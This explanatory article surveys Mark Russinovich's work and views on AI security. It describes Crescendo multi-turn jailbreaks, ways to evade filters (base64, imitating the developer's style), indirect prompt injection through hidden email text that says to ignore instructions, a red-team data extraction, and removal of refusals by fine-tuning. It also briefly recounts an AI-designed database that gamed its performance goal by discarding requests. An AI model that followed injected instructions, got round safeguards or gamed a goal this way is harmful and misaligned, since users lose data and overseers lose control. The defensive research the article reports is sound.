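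The authors reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft three months before publishing it. They sent examples and the tool, and offered to help. According to their ethics statement, no company complained or asked for more time, and one worked with them to improve its filters. Microsoft also told the affected companies about Skeleton Key before publishing, but didn't say in its post how far in advance.

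Their main argument for publishing is that ordinary users could easily find such a simple method anyway, while developers were testing almost entirely against single messages. They released the tool partly because developers can't test for a multi-turn attack with a fixed list of prompts. Each message depends on the model's last reply, so testing requires a tool that can carry on the conversation. The same tool can also produce examples for safety training.

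Other researchers use Crescendo. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of how hostile conversations develop, ran its attacks with PyRIT's version. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's method of writing messages with parts of another attack, X-Teaming. The hybrid did better than either original attack on 19 of 21 models, which makes it more useful to developers testing their models and also to attackers.

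The three-month period looks short in hindsight. OpenAI released GPT-4o after receiving the report, and Crescendo still succeeded on about three-quarters of tasks when Zhang's group tested that model. Companies that don't ask for a delay haven't necessarily fixed the problem. But waiting longer would have protected people only if nobody else had found the method in the meantime, which seems unlikely for an attack made of ordinary questions. There is a strong case for publishing the finding. Releasing a ready-made tool is harder to justify, because the benefit depends on developers using it more than attackers do, which nobody has measured.

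### How current models hold up

Newer models have replaced nearly all the models in the original tests. Several groups have since run Crescendo on HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful tasks. The 2024 paper also used HarmBench, so a rough comparison is possible.

| Target | Tested by | Share of attempts | Share of tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Russinovich and colleagues | 63.2% | 91%, in ten attempts |
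| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | – | 74.2%, in up to 50 exchanges |
| GPT-5 | Zhang and colleagues | – | 24.1%, in up to 50 exchanges |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *CoFiBreak* | 10.7% | 40.9%, in ten attempts |

The last row comes from *CoFiBreak*, an October 2026 paper that introduces a new multi-turn attack. The three groups used different task selections, attackers and judges, so small differences in the table aren't meaningful, but the drop from 63% of attempts to 11% is large.

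A low score against Crescendo in 2026 partly reflects the age of the attack, because attackers have improved too. CoFiBreak's own attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 52.8% of tasks within ten attempts, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro on 89.9%. Its developers trained it only against a small Llama model and replayed the conversations unchanged, so an attacker that adapted to each reply might do better.

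Developers now routinely test for multi-turn attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests with attackers that adjust their strategy over several messages. OpenAI used different attackers from those in training and switched off the filters that protect the public service. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt allowed. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI says that in separate jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

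Anthropic's results are more mixed. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about where a request is heading earlier in a conversation than previous models did. Crescendo depends on a model not raising such concerns early. But Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 did only about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

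Outside testers have found similarly uneven results. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models using one persuasive message per attempt. The success rate fell from 3.00% on Opus 4.8 to 0.42% on the newer Fable 5, then rose to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, which shows that an update can undo a previous model's progress.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and has worked with OpenAI, publishes some of the most recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker measures the chance that a single attempt, using one message or several, gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

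These rates are low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance of success per attempt would become about 25% over ten attempts. In practice the increase is usually smaller, because failed attacks are concentrated on the tasks where a model's defenses are strongest. At 10.7% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed on 68% of tasks against Claude Opus 4.6, but the actual figure was 40.9%.

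In 2024, Russinovich said that susceptibility to jailbreaks "can't be fixed." That has held up so far if it means that no developer can get the success rate of jailbreaks to zero. But rates have fallen so far since then that the remark understates what safety training can achieve.

Some products are also much harder to jailbreak than others. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The same month, the network company Cisco got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five messages. No model was fully resistant, and success rates reached 88%, according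 to Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026).

Testers from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had a similar experience. They ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four chatbots refused at first but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the testers used products that anyone can open in a browser.

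## What does he think a secure AI system requires?

Russinovich starts from the Crescendo paper's assumption that someone will eventually jailbreak any current model. A designer who accepts this has to plan for what happens when the model doesn't refuse.

Russinovich and colleagues describe a jailbreak as an attempt to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Safety training teaches a model to refuse to write a drug recipe, but the model retains whatever it learned about the chemistry.

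In his 2026 interview with OpenSSF, Russinovich explained that his work on GRP-Obliteration used a single prompt, a request for a fake news story that would cause panic. The researchers had a model answer it several times, rewarded the answers that complied best, and repeated this until the model stopped refusing. Afterwards the model would also explain how to make a pipe bomb or break into a car. Practice at writing fake news can't have taught it those things, so it must have known them already.

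Russinovich considers vulnerability to jailbreaks inherent in language models rather than a flaw that better safety training would fix. In *The Price of Intelligence*, an article for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), he and three Microsoft colleagues discuss jailbreaks, hallucination (when a model produces false or invented information), and prompt injection. In *Mr. Brokebot*, a slide deck that draws on the article, Crouch (2025) explains that prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in the data it is processing instead of the user's instructions.

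The article's summary on Russinovich's ACM author page calls the three risks "a significant but surmountable challenge" to the adoption of language models. This is compatible with his less hopeful-sounding remark that jailbreaks "can't be fixed", because a business can work around a weakness that stays in the model. The way to do so is defence in depth, which means using several independent protections so that the failure of one doesn't expose the whole system.

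### The four layers

In its Skeleton Key post, Microsoft recommends four protections on top of a model's own safety training.

An input filter screens each message before the model receives it. This works best against jailbreaks that people copy from one another, because the filter's developers can collect examples. It detects little in Crescendo's messages, which look harmless. A filter that reads only typed text would also miss instructions placed on an image. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the testers put the instructions on an image.

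A developer can use the system message, which holds its standing instructions, to tell the model to resist attempts to undermine its rules. This is easy to add, but it depends on the same model that is under attack. In research that Slashdot covered in July 2026, Cui and her colleagues looked inside several models and found that they seem to identify who is speaking from the style and wording of a text, and rely little on the tags that mark it as the developer's or the user's. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a model by writing text that sounds like the developer. The researchers concluded that no amount of training would fully solve this.

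An output filter checks what the model has written. It is better suited to stopping Crescendo because it can detect a drug recipe however innocently the conversation began. In the Crescendo paper's manual tests, Gemini's filter blocked two texts, a methamphetamine recipe and a sex scene, but let through a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Some of the other texts it let through, such as a blog post calling climate change a hoax, may have been outside the categories it covered.

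Abuse monitoring looks for patterns over time, such as a customer who keeps returning to the same forbidden subject. Microsoft recommends using a separate AI system for this, which it says avoids the influence of malicious instructions. Monitoring can catch a persistent attacker whose individual messages all look harmless, but it may do so only after some attempts have succeeded, and the attacker can open another account.

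These layers protect models that a company runs as a service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can simply leave them out.

### Filters fail too

Filters make mistakes, and many filters are themselves language models. Suppose 10% of attacks get past a model's safety training and the filter misses 10% of harmful replies. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks succeed. If the same tricks work on both, up to 10% could succeed, the same as with no filter.

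There are reasons to expect some overlap. A filter has to screen every message with little computation, so it is often much smaller than the model it protects. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that large models can follow instructions in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, while smaller models may not understand it. An attacker could therefore use a code that only the larger model can read. Attackers also adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper discussed on Simon Willison's Weblog, describes how stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

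Russinovich and his co-authors on the red-teaming paper largely accept the objection. One of their eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete." They aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The result doesn't show how hard that prompt is to find, and a jailbreak that takes months of expert work is a much smaller problem than one that takes an afternoon.

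FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 support this view, because the cost of breaking the four products varied widely. The objection shows that filters don't make a system safe, but Russinovich doesn't claim that they do. The economic argument is weakest for the worst harms. Raising the cost will deter someone who wants a convincing scam email, but may do little to deter a well-funded group that wants a biological weapon.

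### When the model can act

A jailbreak only gets a model to do something it was already able to do. Jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't by itself give the attacker another customer's data or control of the system, as Microsoft noted about Skeleton Key. A jailbroken agent, however, may be able to do anything the user's account has permission to do.

The attacker also doesn't have to be the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a malicious link, and the victim only has to ask for a summary. This is called indirect prompt injection. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) warns that it can lead to stolen data or to unintended actions with the user's credentials.

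Microsoft's red team has used this against real products. In one operation, the testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. They ran the script and extracted private user data. A filter for hateful or violent text would have had little to detect.

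Microsoft's main preventive technique is Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. CentrumXP's *Jak Microsoft zabezpiecza Copilota przed zlosliwymi promptami i exploitowaniem* reports that it reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in such text from more than 20% to below the threshold of detection. That is a large improvement, but its significance depends on how many attacks Microsoft tried and how clever they were. Cui's finding that style influences models more than tags do is a reason to doubt that Spotlighting works this well.

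Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) compares a language model to a drive-through worker who hands over the contents of the cash drawer because a customer included that instruction in an order. It calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" that gets worse when models have tools and act independently.

The red-teaming paper says designers must assume that a model which receives untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. For an agent, this makes permissions more important than filters. The designer has to make sure that the worst command the model can issue is tolerable, for example by requiring a person to approve payments. Russinovich's comparison with a junior employee leads to the same conclusion.

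Crouch warns about agents that combine exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these blocks the usual route for stealing data but makes the agent less useful. For example, an email assistant would be of little use if it couldn't read messages from strangers. Defence in depth still makes sense for agents, but some of the protection has to come from limiting what the agent does, which a company can't buy as an add-on.

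Russinovich and his co-authors hope that prompt injection will become much harder to exploit, as buffer overflows have. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than it has room for, and an attacker uses the excess to take control. These flaws were a widespread problem in the early 2000s, until layers of protection reduced the risk. The comparison may be too optimistic, because programmers can define a buffer overflow exactly and check for it, while a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

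Some of the paper's most useful evidence concerns ordinary software flaws rather than ways to trick language models. One AI product for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and a malicious file could make the server reach Microsoft's internal systems. The developers updated the program and isolated it from the network, as they would for any other software.

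By October 2024, the team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. The paper describes five cases in detail but doesn't report how often each layer stops an attack. It is good evidence that these weaknesses occur in real products, but much weaker evidence about which protections are worth the money.

### Removing the knowledge instead

Unlearning would deal with the problem at its source, since a jailbreak can't extract what a model doesn't know. Russinovich and Ronen Eldan tried this in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), during Russinovich's sabbatical. Their motive was to spare developers from retraining a model, rather than to prevent jailbreaks. As Russinovich explained in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), a developer might discover copyrighted, personal or poisoned data in a model only after spending millions of dollars to train it.

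They chose Harry Potter because language models have learned the books so well. Given a sentence about a boy named Harry going back to school to see his friends, a small Llama model from Meta would name Ron and Hermione, even though the sentence didn't mention Hogwarts.

Eldan and Russinovich first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more likely to produce their characters and places. They compared its predictions with the original model's to find which words depended on knowing the books. They then replaced those words with generic alternatives and trained the original model to predict the alternatives, after which it called Harry's friends Sarah and Joe. This training took about one hour of GPU time and barely changed the model's scores on standard tests.

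The paper claimed that the model had effectively lost its ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content. Its main test was whether the model's replies showed familiarity with the books. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that the same model did well on the familiarity test but answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original model. The unlearned model's internal representations also held a comparable amount of knowledge. The procedure had changed what the model tended to write much more than the knowledge it contained, which is the same shortcoming Russinovich sees in safety training.

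He still described the work on unlearning as "pretty successful" in 2026, but told OpenSSF that he hadn't really seen developers adopt it. He thinks AI companies never had an economic need for it, because they have dealt with copyright through licences and settlements. The incentives are different for dangerous knowledge, but an agent that can search the web may find what its developers removed.

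### Knowing what an agent is

By 2026, Russinovich was putting more emphasis on attestation, hardware-backed proof of exactly what software a machine is running. Conventional identity systems give a program a name and a credential. He considers this insufficient for agents: "You need to know what it is, not who it is." For an agent, that includes its model, training data, context, tools and current task.

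The technology for this is confidential computing, which runs software in a protected area of the processor. The hardware measures what goes into that area, normally by computing a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware then signs the result, and another system can check the signature before trusting the agent. Russinovich wants the same kind of record for the whole software build process, kept in a ledger that nobody can change without being detected. Microsoft already does this internally and offers a public service called Signing Transparency.

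Attestation would help with one problem his own research exposed. An open-weight model can keep its original name after someone puts it through GRP-Obliteration, but its fingerprint would change.

Attestation wouldn't stop prompt injection, because a genuine agent can still follow instructions in a malicious email. Russinovich's ACM author page also lists an article on a related limitation, which is that users can authenticate the code in a protected area but "also need evidence this code is trustworthy." Attestation can prove which model is running, but only testing can provide evidence that the model behaves well.

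### Hallucinations and checking

Russinovich told OpenSSF in 2024 that hallucination was the biggest obstacle to using AI where mistakes have serious consequences. He said that even with measures to reduce hallucination, the rate was between 5% and 20% or 30% on tasks unlike the model's training data. He was particularly worried about systems in which several agents pass work to each other, because each agent can treat what the previous one made up as fact. If each of a dozen exchanges had a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 46%.

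He again recommends layers of safeguards, with more checking where a mistake could do more damage. Someone can check code, for example, by reading it, running it and then writing tests for it.

Two years later he was, if anything, more exasperated. He told OpenSSF that he had asked all the main chatbots what he would be speaking about at Microsoft's Build conference, and every one got it at least slightly wrong. One named keynotes from two years earlier. He also cited the HalluHard benchmark, on which leading models hallucinated at rates of 30% to 60% even with web search. The benchmark is meant to be difficult, so its rates are probably much higher than those in everyday use, and developers have since released newer models. His prediction that hallucinations "are not going to go away" could hold even if they become much rarer.

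### Flaws, fixes and junior engineers

AI has also made conventional software security more urgent. Russinovich calls the present situation a "rolling Y2K", after the effort in the 1990s to fix programs that couldn't handle dates in the year 2000. Programmers had years to make those fixes. Attackers can now use AI to find flaws in existing software, and he thinks defenders have weeks or months to find and fix them first.

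Rapid response was already a priority for OpenSSF before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and the model made it much more urgent. This led to the Akrites Foundation, which collects reports of flaws in open-source software, removes duplicates and develops fixes for the most serious flaws. It gives the fixes to operators of critical infrastructure before the flaws are made public, on the assumption that attackers will exploit them as soon as they are disclosed.

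Speaking a few weeks after Build, Russinovich expected the backlog to clear in six to nine months, which would be late 2026 or early 2027. He also wants developers to have AI models examine all new code before release.

He estimates that AI now makes him five to ten times as productive at coding, up from one and a half to two times with earlier chat-based assistants, and he no longer writes code himself. But he thinks the tools still need an expert. His favourite example comes from Ion Stoica's lab at Berkeley, where researchers had an AI system design a database for maximum performance. Nobody had specified that the database shouldn't discard requests, so when they began to queue up, it improved its performance by throwing some away.

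Russinovich and his Microsoft colleague Scott Hanselman discuss the problem this creates in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*. Companies have less reason to hire beginners when an expert with AI can do so much more, and beginners who rely on AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes. In ten years there could be too few people able to supervise it. Azure is running a pilot of what they call preceptorship, which pairs junior engineers with experienced ones who make them work through difficult problems themselves. The idea is sensible, but a pilot won't change the fact that competitors can later hire the engineers a company has paid to train.

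Russinovich also said he doesn't "ever" see AI turning a specification into a complex system perfectly without expert oversight. Human teams don't build complex systems perfectly either, and he said that only a year earlier he still had to work on the code himself.

### Catastrophic risk

The red-teaming paper lists how to test models for persuasion, deception and replication among its open problems, a question also asked by people who worry about losing control of AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues reject the idea that technical advances alone could guarantee AI safety, and quote the startup Safe Superintelligence as an example of that hope. They argue that economics, repeated rounds of testing and repair, and regulation matter too.

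The paper, which has 26 authors including Russinovich, doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Neither of his OpenSSF interviewers asked him about loss of control, so those conversations don't show what he thinks about it. The database that discarded requests is a small example of a system pursuing a badly stated goal, a central concern in the debate about loss of control, but he told the story as a lesson about writing specifications.
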